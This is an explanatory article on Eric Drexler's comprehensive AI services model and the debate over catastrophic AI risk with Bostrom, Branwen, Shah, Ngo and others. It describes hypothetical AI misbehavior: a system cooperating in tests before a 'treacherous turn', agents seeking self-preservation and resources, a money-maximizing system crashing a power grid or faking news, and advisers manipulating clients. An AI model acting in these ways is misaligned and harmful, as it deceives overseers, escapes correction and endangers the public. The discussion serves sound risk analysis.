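# Catastrophic risks in Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services model

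## Arguments about AI catastrophe before 2019, and the services alternative

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how very capable artificial intelligence could develop. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an alternative to the picture that then dominated discussion of catastrophic risk from AI, in which a single machine far more intelligent than any person pursues its own goals. In Drexler's model, many systems each perform particular tasks, which he called services, for a user or another system. Together these services cover everything people want done, including developing new services, and no single system has to be good at everything. Drexler named several dangers that would remain in such a world.

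Drexler first became known for molecular nanotechnology, the idea of manufacturing with machines the size of molecules, which his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularized. He took a doctorate on the subject at MIT in 1991 under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The book also introduced "grey goo", an out-of-control swarm of self-replicating machines. Drexler later argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. He makes a similar argument about AI, that people could build the feared machine but can have the benefits without it.

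### Bostrom's argument

Drexler was answering an argument best known from *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Brundage (2015) noted in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, that the topic had until then mostly stayed in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. Bostrom examined whether a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability in virtually all areas, would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He concluded that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome unless people take great care to prevent it.

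The argument starts with a machine that can improve itself. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1966 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort going into improvement ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving further ("recalcitrance"). At first human developers supply the effort. Past a crossover point the system supplies most of it, so every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. Unless the difficulty rises just as fast, growth accelerates. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate rise likely enough to plan for, though he did not rule out a slow one.

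In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Because such skill can serve any end, an extremely intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom noted that it leaves open how hard any given goal would be to build in. He thought a goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build in than human values.

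Theorists often model a goal-directed machine as a utility maximizer. Such an agent assigns a number *u(o)*, the utility, to every possible outcome *o*. For each action *a* open to it, it works out the expected utility

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u(o)*,

that is, the utility of each outcome multiplied by the probability that the action leads there, summed over all outcomes. It then takes the action with the highest total. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions of consistency must choose as if it were doing this sum. Many people in the AI safety debate took the theorem as a reason to expect advanced AI to look like a utility maximizer.

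Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, links harmless-sounding goals to dangerous behavior. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals have reason to adopt them. He listed five:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can still work toward its goal;
- goal-content integrity (keeping the goal unchanged), because an agent whose goal has changed will stop working toward the old one;
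- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning makes for better decisions;
- technological perfection, because better technology gets more out of the same inputs;
- resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

A goal that sounds small does not necessarily remove these reasons. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is "to make 32 paperclips". After making them, the agent still cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. If it is 99.9 percent sure, one more inspection might make it 99.99 percent sure. Although that gain is tiny, a strict utility maximizer would inspect again, and keep gathering resources for further inspections, unless continuing carried a penalty or another action scored higher.

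None of this threatens humanity while people can still overrule the machine. The argument therefore also depends on what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, in which one project gets so far ahead of all the others that its system can impose its goals on the whole world. A system in that position with the goal of calculating pi would have reason to take unlimited resources and remove potential threats to itself. People are potential threats, and they are also made of matter it could use. Even without any hostility toward people, the system would have reason to eliminate them if it expected to calculate more digits of pi without them.

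Bostrom (2014), in the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, argued that developers cannot rely on testing to show that a system is safe, because of what he called the "treacherous turn". A system with bad goals does best by cooperating while it is weak, so safe and unsafe systems should both behave well in tests. The turn does not require deceit from the start. An AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy may give useful advice and earn money for years, until it becomes able to put electrodes into the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. But if good behavior never counts as evidence of good goals, no amount of testing could reassure anyone, and the excerpt gives no rule for how much weight a long safe record should carry.

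The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) mapped the reasoning of Bostrom's book premise by premise in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. In his reconstruction, the takeover scenario draws on the machine's power to seize the world's resources, on orthogonality and on instrumental convergence. Early critics questioned whether a machine would gain that power. Brundage's review cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that intelligence consists of many good mental modules, with no one place to improve it, so a single project could hardly outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology strongly speeds its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, thought that growing complexity might stall research. All three objections concern how fast or how far one system could advance. Drexler was willing to grant very fast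 progress but denied that it had to take place inside an agent.

### Progress without a self-improving agent

In this debate, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent is a single self-modifying system with general abilities that pursues goals in the world. Drexler argued that such an agent has no natural role in the improvement of AI. If advances in AI allow people to automate all human tasks bit by bit, he reasoned, they also allow people to automate AI research and development, and each step speeds up the steps that follow. The logic is hard to fault, but it depends entirely on the assumption that all human tasks can be automated this way, and it gives no dates. As evidence that the process had begun, Drexler pointed to work from 2017 in which programs searched for better neural network designs and training algorithms. He conceded that humans still had to define what those programs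 searched through, and that fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time.

The result is the feedback Good described, spread across a whole field. One system proposes network designs, another runs training, another tests the results, and another designs chips. None needs to be competent at everything, and none rewrites itself. Drexler compared this to the existing research community, where loosely connected people and tools improve the technology without any single one being the thing that is improved.

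The model also separates development from use. A development process builds and trains a system, testers examine it, and users then receive a fixed product that need not go on learning. Drexler thought discussions of superintelligence had conflated two senses of the word "intelligent". We call a child intelligent for the capacity to learn, and an expert intelligent for competence. People have both, but software can easily have one without the other, so a system can be extremely competent at its task while being unable to change itself or build other systems. When it needs improving, developers can pool the experience of many copies, train a new version and test that before release.

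Generality then belongs to the collection. If the available services include the service of developing new services, then somebody who needs a task done that no existing system can do can have a system built for it. Drexler regarded this open-ended ability to produce new abilities as general intelligence in the sense that matters in practice. "Comprehensive" does not mean that every service exists already, only that the whole set can be extended to any task. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico on January 3, 2019, compared the two models along these lines:

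| | AGI-agent model | AI-services model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical form | Distinct agents | Networked services |
| Standard for judging an action | One utility function for everything | The objective of the task |
| Default goals | Resources and autonomy | Completing the task |
| Effect of stronger optimization | More power and generality | More effectiveness and focus |
| Source of recursive improvement | An agent that improves itself | Automated AI research |
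| Course of rapid progress | Autonomous and abrupt | Managed, potentially swift |

Drexler also responded to the theorem about utility by pointing out that its conditions are very easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, as does one that values all outcomes equally, or one that acts only once, since a single choice cannot contradict another. A service can therefore be rational in the technical sense without having any plans for the world. Many rational agents also do not automatically form one large rational agent, because there is no standard way to combine their utilities, and some may have opposed jobs, such as proposing a design and finding fault with it. So the mathematics alone does not force advanced AI to become a single power-seeking agent, but the theorem does not show whether engineers or market forces might push it in that direction.

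### The translation example

Drexler's main illustration is machine translation, a task that ends once the system has turned a text in one language into a text in another. To translate superbly, a system would need enormous knowledge of human motives, cultural references, sport, history, chemistry and engineering, since people write about all of these. Google's translation systems of 2016 and 2017 had moved some way in this direction. Google trained one on tens of millions of sentence pairs in its experiments, and a single network with 278 million parameters (adjustable numbers) could handle twelve language pairs. In the multilingual system, sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal patterns whatever language they were in. Drexler took this as a sign that the system represented meaning largely independently of language, though it still only translated text.

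Even if a translator like this were superintelligent, it would have little reason to pursue Bostrom's convergent aims. Surviving past the end of a sentence would not help it translate the sentence, and acquiring more computers would take time and effort away from translating. Knowing how a power grid works would help it translate a manual for one, but would give it no reason to interfere with the grid. Developers who select for speed and low cost as well as quality also select against any computation that goes into other plans. Drexler argued more generally that the harder developers optimize a system for a bounded task, one with limits on its time, resources and scope, the less room it has for anything else.

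Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit the reach of his instrumental convergence thesis. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, then a superintelligence can have the goal of translating a paragraph within one second. Bostrom had left room for such goals. He claimed instrumental convergence only for "a wide range of final goals", and his reasoning about self-preservation begins by supposing a goal that "extends some way into the future". Drexler added that goals outside that range are ordinary and may include nearly all the work people would pay for. In his account, even the tasks of running a world of AI services are limited in this way, including asking users what they want, choosing a system, monitoring its quality and upgrading it.

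Safety in the translation example comes from the limits on time and resources, and from the fact that the system's only output is a text. A narrow subject is not enough. Drexler recalled Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine set to play the best possible game of chess could pursue that goal by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery, and chess is as narrow a subject as translation. A system told to find the best possible translation, with no limit on time or computing, would be in the same position as Minsky's chess player or the agent with its 32 paperclips. Drexler thought limits on time and resources come naturally with practical work, because clients want results without undue cost or delay.

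The translation example shows that vast knowledge need not bring a motive for seeking power. It is weaker evidence about how many tasks are like translation, which Drexler called an open question. He contrasted translation with autonomous corporations maximizing profit without constraint, where similar understanding would bring "enormous risks". His claim that training for a task displaces other plans rested, in 2019, on an argument about efficiency, because nobody could yet have run experiments on superintelligent systems.

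### How the report came about, and what kind of claim it makes

Drexler wrote the text as a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions in the AI safety community. The Future of Humanity Institute, where he was working, published the collection in January 2019. It has forty numbered sections that overlap and can stand alone. In the preface, Drexler apologized for shifts in his terminology, which he had made only a modest effort to harmonize.

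Drexler wrote the report from inside the community whose assumptions he disputes. He thanked Bostrom for "formulating hard questions", along with many others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on the danger of superintelligence, and Paul Christiano, whose research on human oversight he drew on. He had also presented the ideas at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. One of the ideas, a method for getting trustworthy answers out of untrusted AI systems, dated back to the conversation around 1990, when Minsky encouraged him to write it up. By his own account, he put it off for more than 25 years.

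Drexler considered CAIS both a forecast and advice, or, in the words of the slides, "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He argued that AI already advances through increasingly automated research and reaches people as products that perform tasks, and that this pattern can continue without a break up to superintelligent abilities. He advised developers to keep to the pattern deliberately, because doing so avoids the risks of self-modifying agents. He considered it fortunate that the forecast and the advice agree, since people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures do not slow them down.

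The description and the advice need different evidence, however. If a developer builds a general, open-ended agent, that counts against the description but not against the advice, which may become more urgent. The advice would also be pointless if nobody could depart from it. Drexler plainly thought that somebody could, because he expected a world with advanced services to make AGI agents easier to build. He regarded it as a robust claim that, whatever one expects of agents in the end, increasingly general services at a superintelligent level should arrive before them, and that any such agent would enter a world that already has those services.

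## The dangers named in the 2019 report and how serious it judged them

Drexler described the dangers of a world with comprehensive AI services in Section 14 of his report, titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". The section fills fewer than five of the report's roughly 190 pages. He was writing about future systems, and thought that the AI of 2019 posed no catastrophic risk, partly because it could do so little. He began with a benefit of such a world, that people would already have powerful tools for managing any AGI agent built later. He then described five dangers.

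| Danger | How services could bring it about | How serious Drexler called it | What he proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AGI agents | Somebody uses advanced services to build a general, autonomous system that modifies itself | "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", if nobody properly directs or constrains the agents | Research on using services to reduce the risk, including help with building safe agents |
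| Bad actors | People use services to do deliberate harm | No scale given | AI-based detection and defense, and the study of new policies |
| Disruptive applications | A service that helps one person threatens another's business, job, privacy or military security | No scale given | No specific remedy; he expected political, legal and economic questions |
| Seductive applications | Services please people while harming them | "enormous scope" for such harm | No specific remedy; he called the questions "potentially intractable" |
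| Emergent agent-like behavior | Connected services begin to act toward goals that nobody designed | "potentially risky" | Research on designing stable, transparent systems and on how agents behave |

People who can use AI services to build a system for any task can also use them to build an agent. Most agents would be useful products with stable, limited abilities, but the same services could build the kind of agent Bostrom had warned about. Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, so it may be hard to tell when a product has become dangerous.

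Drexler discussed bad actors in three sentences, in which he treated AI services as neutral in themselves, noted that people can already use AI to do intentional harm, and expected better services to give such people more power. He named no weapon or target and did not estimate how many people an attack might hurt. He added that advanced services could also help detect and stop attackers, but did not judge there which side would gain more.

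### How much the difference in severity means

Within Section 14, Drexler used the words "catastrophic or even existential" only for AGI agents. He gave no probability for any of the five dangers, and the text does not show that he thought the other four were minor. We can infer very little from his wording about how he would have ranked them.

Drexler's wording probably reflects his audience. Many of his intended readers already regarded AGI agents as an existential risk, so he could use the phrase without arguing for it. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his 2023 review of the report, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated". These readers had no similarly agreed label for misuse and disruption.

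Elsewhere in the 2019 report, Drexler wrote more strongly about what people might do, calling bad actors and their actions "a crucial concern" for anyone planning a safe transition to superintelligent AI. He also warned that faster progress would leave more room for bad choices and "potentially severe risks". His most vivid example, which he called "unpleasantly realistic", is a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error guided by a score. Its owners give it full access to the internet and to other AI services, and score it on how much money flows into certain accounts. The system might place a bet that pays off when prices fall, and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make them fall.

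Drexler's headings overlap. In Section 14, he mentioned money-maximizing systems under emergent behavior, although people would build them on purpose, and said that they present "particularly difficult problems". In another section, he gave the open-ended use of the internet to gain wealth as an example of what bad actors might do. A money-making system with enough autonomy and general ability would also be a dangerous AGI agent. Since one system could fit three of the five headings, the headings are more useful as a list of ways harm could occur than as categories for counting disasters.

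### Disruption of jobs, privacy and military security

Disruptive applications can do harm even when nobody intends any. Drexler wrote that "one person's service may be another person's threat", and he expected more capable services to continue an already visible trend. He was especially wary of systems that can act flexibly in the world, and much less worried about a system that only proves theorems, because flexible systems could compete with people anywhere from factories to battlefields, or manipulate politics.

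Jobs, privacy and military security get modest attention in the report. The one-sentence summary opening Section 14 mentions dangerous agents, bad actors and seductive applications, but not disruption. In his overview, Drexler classed economic disruption, destabilizing military uses, criminal use and unpredictable failures as "conventional" risks of AI, in contrast to "extreme" risks.

The remedies Drexler offered for other dangers do not help much here. AI-based defenses may stop an attacker, but a company that replaces its staff with cheaper software is not attacking anyone. Drexler noted that both sides in such disputes may have "conflicting yet legitimate interests". Somebody has to decide whose interests should prevail, and better security technology does not help with that decision.

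Drexler did not say at what point disruption would become a catastrophe. One strict test is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which requires any loss short of extinction to be permanent. A disruption that people can later reverse does not qualify, however painful it is.

Losing most jobs to AI would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe if people kept an income and enough political power to change course. It could become one if the owners of AI services no longer needed anyone else's work, taxes or consent, and everyone else permanently lost the power to change this.

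The loss of privacy could also be permanent if constant surveillance allowed a government to detect and stop every attempt to replace it. The same technology may also be used for protection, since Drexler's plan for defending the world against dangerous agents includes continuing surveillance of physical threats. He wanted the surveillance to be no stricter than necessary, but acknowledged that the plan raised deep questions about law and political order.

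Military disruption could lead to catastrophe most directly, because a war between nuclear powers could kill enormous numbers of people within hours. Drexler pointed to the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive preparations look threatening to another and set off an arms race. He did not describe how AI services would start a particular war. If "catastrophe" means millions of deaths, a nuclear war would qualify even if civilization recovered, while most economic disruption would not.

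These paths are possibilities, and the 2019 report does not estimate how likely any of them is. By 2023 Drexler thought that concerns about economic, political and military disruption applied "with full force". He thought large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had made the risks in Section 14 "more concrete and urgent", but he still set no threshold for catastrophe.

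### Services that please the people they harm

Users may welcome a seductive application even while it harms them. Drexler's examples, already familiar in 2019, were AI that made games more addictive, AI that surrounded people with opinions they liked, and AI that made messages appealing whether or not they were true. He also mentioned XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to form supportive emotional relationships with users and to keep conversations going as long as possible. Long conversations may be good for a lonely person, but their length is poor evidence of a benefit.

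He explained how a similar problem can arise in a system that gives advice. Let *p* be the probability that a client follows a piece of advice, and *V* the value of the result if the client does. If ignored advice is worth nothing, then the expected value of giving it is

*p* × *V*.

A developer who trains the system for results will reward it for raising both *p*, the probability that the client follows its advice, and *V*, the result if the client does. The system can raise *p* by hiding a cost or exaggerating a benefit. Drexler proposed training it for *V* alone. It is then not rewarded for persuasion, and can offer several options with honest estimates of their costs, benefits and risks.

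This solves the problem inside one system but not in a market. If clients choose the adviser whose answers appeal to them most, the persuasive adviser wins customers and the honest one may disappear. Drexler recognized this problem and expected AI to allow deception on a vastly larger scale "in pursuit of profit and power". He thought that human use of this ability would probably be "the leading concern" as AI advanced, a much stronger judgment than any he made about seductive applications in Section 14. But this judgment is about which problem would be most prominent, and it does not imply that deception could end civilization.

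### Competition, a danger outside the list

Competition drives the advice problem, but it has no entry of its own in Section 14. Drexler discussed it in separate parts of the report, and his view depended on what people were competing over:

- In basic AI research, he argued, people can set goals and watch for trouble without slowing the work, so a race need not sacrifice safety. He did not extend this argument to products that act in the world.
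- In the market for advice and information, he expected competition to favor manipulative systems unless something pushed the other way.
- In war and finance, he expected people to give AI control of fast tactical decisions, but saw little reason for them to give up control of strategy.
- Among AI developers, he thought that rapid progress based on private tools could leave one group far ahead of the rest.

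The concentration of AI capabilities may be the most serious danger, although Drexler discussed it calmly. He observed that concentrating capabilities in one place might make them easier to control, while dividing them among organizations might make those organizations more open and more dependent on one another. Elsewhere in the report, he accepted that a large lead in automated AI research could bring what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. In a world of AI services, a company or government might hold that advantage without any AI rebelling. A permanent dictatorship built on such a lead could meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but Drexler did not say how large he thought this danger was.

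### Why reckless developers count as bad actors

In his preface, Drexler suggested that problems about what advanced AI systems "might choose to do" are relatively tractable, which draws attention to "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities". Even if a translation service has no use for more computers, the company that sells it may want more computers, money and influence for as long as it exists. Drexler thought it natural for human organizations to pursue Bostrom's instrumental goals "hotly" with the help of AI services. Instrumental convergence therefore remains a concern, and the agents it applies to now include organizations.

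Drexler also used the term "bad actor" more broadly than most people would. While discussing medical research, he reasoned that if safety need not slow development much, then "unsafe development is best viewed as a bad-actor risk". He later gave the same label to building systems that "serve abhorrent purposes" or are "radically unsafe", and he explicitly included actions that lead to the classic danger from AGI agents.

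Suppose a company skips its safety tests to save three months, and the agent it releases starts seizing computers to protect itself. AI safety researchers would usually call this misalignment, because the agent is pursuing goals its developers did not want. The company is a bad actor by Drexler's definition, because it could have taken a safer course without giving up much. The two descriptions are compatible, and the table applies both to this case and three others.

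| Case | Judged by the system's behavior | Judged by Drexler's broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses an obedient service in an attack | Misuse | Bad actor |
| A company skips tests and releases an agent with unwanted goals | Misalignment | Bad actor |
| A careful developer tests thoroughly, and the agent still has unwanted goals | Misalignment | Accident |
| Services that are safe separately interact in a harmful way nobody could foresee | Misalignment of the whole system | Accident |

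Any count of dangers from "misuse" and "misalignment" therefore depends heavily on whether reckless developers are classed as bad actors. If they are, misuse includes most deliberate building of unsafe AGI agents, as well as the only danger that Drexler called existential in Section 14. His short entry on bad actors covers only deliberate harm, so anyone who reads only that entry will underestimate how much of the total danger he traced to human choices.

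The broad definition of a bad actor is reasonable only if safety takes little extra time or money, as Drexler acknowledges with his "if". If careful development takes twice as long, and any company that takes the time will lose to a rival that does not, a developer who cuts corners is responding to pressure that would move many ordinary people. Calling this developer a bad actor may be fair morally, but it suggests that the remedy is to catch a few unusually reckless people, when the larger problem is that every developer has a reason to be reckless.

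The definition also affects how to read Drexler's 2023 forecast that "misaligned humans" would be "the dominant threat", through "irresponsibility, power-seeking, or malice". Because the list includes irresponsibility, a runaway machine built by a careless company would also count in favor of the forecast. The forecast therefore doesn't have to mean that criminals and tyrants will do more damage than runaway machines. Drexler stressed in the same review that his model was meant to add to existing concerns about agents, not replace them.

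### Avoidable, but perhaps sooner than expected

In the overview of the 2019 report, Drexler wrote that extreme risks "may be relatively avoidable" but "could arise more quickly than expected". He expected conventional harms such as abuse and economic disruption to come sooner too, perhaps in more acute forms.

Both judgments follow from research automation, which would bring every ability sooner, including the ability to plan and act without supervision, but would also let people get general abilities without building an AGI agent. In his workshop slides, Drexler described autonomous AGI as "uniquely valuable" in the older model and "needlessly risky" in his own.

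He had another reason to expect speed, which was that computers might already be powerful enough. Drexler compared the human brain with a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. He started with a task that software did about as well as people, such as sorting images into 1,000 classes. At ten images a second, the software needed about 10¹⁰ operations a second, or 1/100,000 of the machine. He guessed that the equivalent work would occupy about one percent of the brain's visual cortex, or 1/1,000 of the whole brain. The ratio of the two fractions gives an estimate of how the machine compares with the brain:

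(1/1,000) ÷ (1/100,000) = 100.

The machine has a hundred times the brain's capacity by this estimate. Similar calculations gave ratios of 1,000 for speech recognition and 100 for translation. If they are right, a breakthrough in software would not have to wait for better hardware. But the calculations rely on guesses about how much of the brain each task uses, and other methods give very different answers. Drexler cited work by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom on simulating the brain at several levels of detail, which implies ratios of machine to brain capacity from 1 down to one ten-millionth.

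Speed could also make the risks harder to avoid. Drexler expected developers to learn from small failures before they faced large ones, much as small aircraft crashed before large ones did. If automation squeezes ten years of progress into one, the small failures may still come first, but developers will have far less time to understand them and change their methods. Drexler recognized that the potential for change might be "unprecedented", and his hope of a safe outcome depended on "informed caution and a security mindset".

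Drexler saw little practical reason to build AGI agents, but he knew that many people dreamed of doing so, and he thought that somebody probably would "unless actively prevented".

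## Whether people would build dangerous agents anyway: the dispute since January 2019

Drexler's critics mostly shared his expectation that somebody would build AGI agents, but thought he had underestimated the reasons for doing so. Governments and companies might manage to stop such agents from being built if only a few enthusiasts want them, but will build them themselves if agents do better work than services.

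### Why Drexler saw little reason to build AGI agents

In Sections 11 to 13 of the 2019 report, Drexler answered two arguments that AGI agents were unavoidable. One was that AI that can improve AI would turn into such an agent almost by itself. Drexler again pointed to research automation in reply, arguing that developers with a system that could redesign itself would have little reason to confine that ability to a machine they could not inspect.

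The other argument was that AGI agents would be so valuable that people would build them anyway. Drexler replied that no single job requires every ability an AI could have, and that "comprehensive" in his model is as broad as "general" in AGI. Anyone who understands the model and still thinks an AGI agent could do more must believe that comprehensive services are infeasible or incoherent.

This argument is less conclusive than it seems, because two suppliers can cover the same tasks at very different speeds and prices. But Drexler also thought that AGI agents would be harder to build. An agent that improves itself has to contain the equivalent of a whole automated research field, and an agent that can do anything has to contain the equivalent of every service, along with some way of coordinating them. Combining all this in one system removes none of the work, and it adds the problem of giving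 that system goals that lead it to do all the useful tasks and nothing else. Developers would also lose the ability to test parts separately or have independent systems criticize each other's proposals. Drexler thought that AGI agents would need conceptual breakthroughs, while services would grow out of existing practice.

Drexler's conclusion that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" applies only to agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals. He counted agents with stable, limited abilities among the services and expected people to want them. He granted that scientific curiosity would lead some people to build humanlike agents anyway, but held that the stronger motives of military competition, economic competition and human welfare did not in themselves require such agents. Several of his critics defended the value of agents in general, which he had not denied.

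Drexler weakened this conclusion in Section 12.10. He conceded that services make AGI agents easier to build, that somebody will probably build one unless prevented, and that "no bright line" separates safe services from unsafe agents. He described AGI as a possible branch off the path to comprehensive services, so a developer could reach an unsafe agent by gradually extending a safe product. If the incentive is weak, fewer people will try to build an AGI agent, but that doesn't stop the few who badly want one, and their job gets easier as services improve.

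### A system that maximizes money

The money-making system mentioned earlier comes from Section 18 of the report, which is otherwise fairly reassuring about reinforcement learning. Drexler separated the developers, the training program and the trained system in that section. The "reward" is a number that the training program uses to adjust the trained system, and the trained system does not necessarily seek it. Keeping these levels apart gives people places to inspect or interrupt the process.

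In the money-making system the levels run together, because it learns while acting on the live internet. Its score over any period is

*R* = money in − money out.

Training strengthens whatever behavior raised *R*. One way to raise it is a short position, in which a trader borrows *N* shares, sells them at today's price *P*₀, buys them back later at *P*₁ and returns them. The profit, leaving out fees, is

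*N* × (*P*₀ − *P*₁).

Suppose the system shorts a million shares of an electricity company at $50. It makes $1 million if the price drifts down to $49, and $20 million if a blackout or a false news story pushes the price to $30. Its score is twenty times higher in the second case, with nothing deducted for the people left without power. Once the system finds a way to cause such a fall, training rewards it far more for causing falls than for predicting small ones.

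The danger in this example comes from the owner's decisions to set an objective with no upper limit and to let the system pursue it with real money on a live network. The system does not need a wish to survive or any hostility to people. If the owner asked it to earn $10,000 by Friday through one licensed exchange, and gave it no other access, it would lose the means to attack a power grid and most of its reason to do so. It might still cheat to reach the smaller target.

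The example of a machine that profits by damaging companies counts against the claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value. Such a machine would harm the economy as a whole, but it could make whoever owns its accounts rich. Drexler compared agents and services by the useful work they can do, and services may do just as well on that measure. But people also build things to get a larger share of existing wealth. He recognized that some people might do this, and wrote of the "possibility (or likelihood)" that somebody would build money-maximizers. If that is likely, at least one kind of open-ended agent has a value that some people will find compelling.

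### Tools that work better when they act

The argument that money and speed favor agents is older than Drexler's report. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on statistics and AI, made it in response to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that very capable AI could remain a tool. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and a person then decides whether to drive it. An agent would score the routes the same way and then start driving. Karnofsky thought developers could nearly always leave out that last step, and so have the intelligence without the danger.

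Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that leaving out the last step costs too much. Suppose people account for a share *h* of the time that a process takes, and the machine's part becomes *k* times faster. The whole process then becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/*h*. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading system, no improvement in the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The better the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the supervisor, even if quality suffers somewhat.

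Decisions may not get any worse when people play a smaller part in them. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the programs and picked among their suggestions. By about 2007, he wrote, the programs were so strong that human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

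His other argument is that the freedom to act makes a system more intelligent. A medical trial that adjusts itself as results come in can often reach an answer with fewer patients than a trial with a fixed plan. Similarly, an AI that chooses which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source should beat one that cannot choose. He also gave a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting and so do exactly what a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

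The proof compares only performance and leaves out the harm an agent might do while learning. Branwen also used such a broad idea of agency that even a translation network has some, because it decides which words to concentrate on. Drexler's services could make that kind of decision too. In a 2019 email, Drexler wrote that flexible computation for bounded tasks "seems simply useful", whatever the planning horizon. Branwen's argument about intelligence is therefore a good reason to expect services that plan and choose within a task, but not a reason to expect goals that continue after the task ends. His economic argument does give a reason to expect such goals, because an agent's owner may want unlimited money or market share and may pass that goal on to the machine.

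### One large system or many small ones

The first detailed replies to the report appeared in January 2019 and accepted much of it. Rohin Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher who summarized the report for the online forum LessWrong, and Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, both expected capable services to arrive before any superhuman AGI agent. Ngo thought services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs by then. But both doubted that services could stay competitive once somebody could build a unified agent.

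Shah's reason was the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train one network to turn raw input into final output instead of building separate parts and joining them. This had worked better than more structured designs in image recognition and language processing, and robotics seemed to be following the same trend. He therefore expected a single agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks.

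Drexler had already asked in Section 17 what it would mean to train one system end to end on everything. Conversation and driving have different inputs and standards of success, and researchers were still struggling to transfer learning even between similar video games. He also thought that some knowledge is easier to learn outside the task. Children chasing balls are rare on roads but common on playgrounds, so a self-driving car would benefit from using a separate, broader model of how people behave. In his emails to Shah, Drexler attributed the intuition that agents are more flexible and efficient to an "illusion of simplicity", created by hiding a complicated mechanism inside a box.

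After this exchange, Shah split the dispute into two questions. The first was whether advanced systems would have distinct parts that people can inspect, or would be opaque and tightly integrated. He still disagreed with Drexler here, since he expected integrated systems to replace modular ones task by task. The second was whether integrated systems would pursue long-term goals, and he was not sure how much he and Drexler disagreed about this. He thought it reasonable to predict that such systems would specialize in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans, but he still worried that training might produce an unintended planner inside the system. Drexler could therefore be wrong about the structure of advanced AI and still be right that most of it would behave like his translator.

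Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He doubted that complex work divides neatly. To write his own comments, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed in conversation and kept revising as he wrote, and he could not see how separate services would share it. He accepted that an AGI might have parts, but he objected to requiring that people specify or even understand them, because nobody knows the best way to divide up thinking. Without that requirement, he noted, each lobe of the human brain could count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

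In Ngo's most concrete scenario, a company uses one AI service for strategic advice and another to carry out the advice. Once the chief executive can no longer improve on either, the company has no reason to keep a chief executive. The narrow systems then merge into a larger one that makes decisions and acts on them, and the owners may tell it to "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. The instruction is close to the one in Drexler's own money-flow example, so the two men disagreed more about how to describe this danger than about the danger itself.

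Ngo thought superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent would, so he argued that researchers should keep working mainly on agents. If agents posed a 50 percent risk and services a 5 percent risk, reducing the risk from agents by a tenth would remove 5 percentage points, more than the 4.5 removed by reducing the risk from services by nine tenths. These figures are illustrative, and the argument fails if the risk from services is much easier to reduce.

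In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, asked why anybody would wait for a unified agent. He argued that somebody could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and connect both to the internet. Shah answered that Drexler would not call this an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the whole system toward a single goal and people could read the plans before acting on them. But Dai was thinking of a builder in a hurry, who would skip the human-readable plans and have the planner send instructions directly to the service that carries them out. A planner told to cure cancer might then produce a plan that kills everyone, and nobody would see it in time to stop it.

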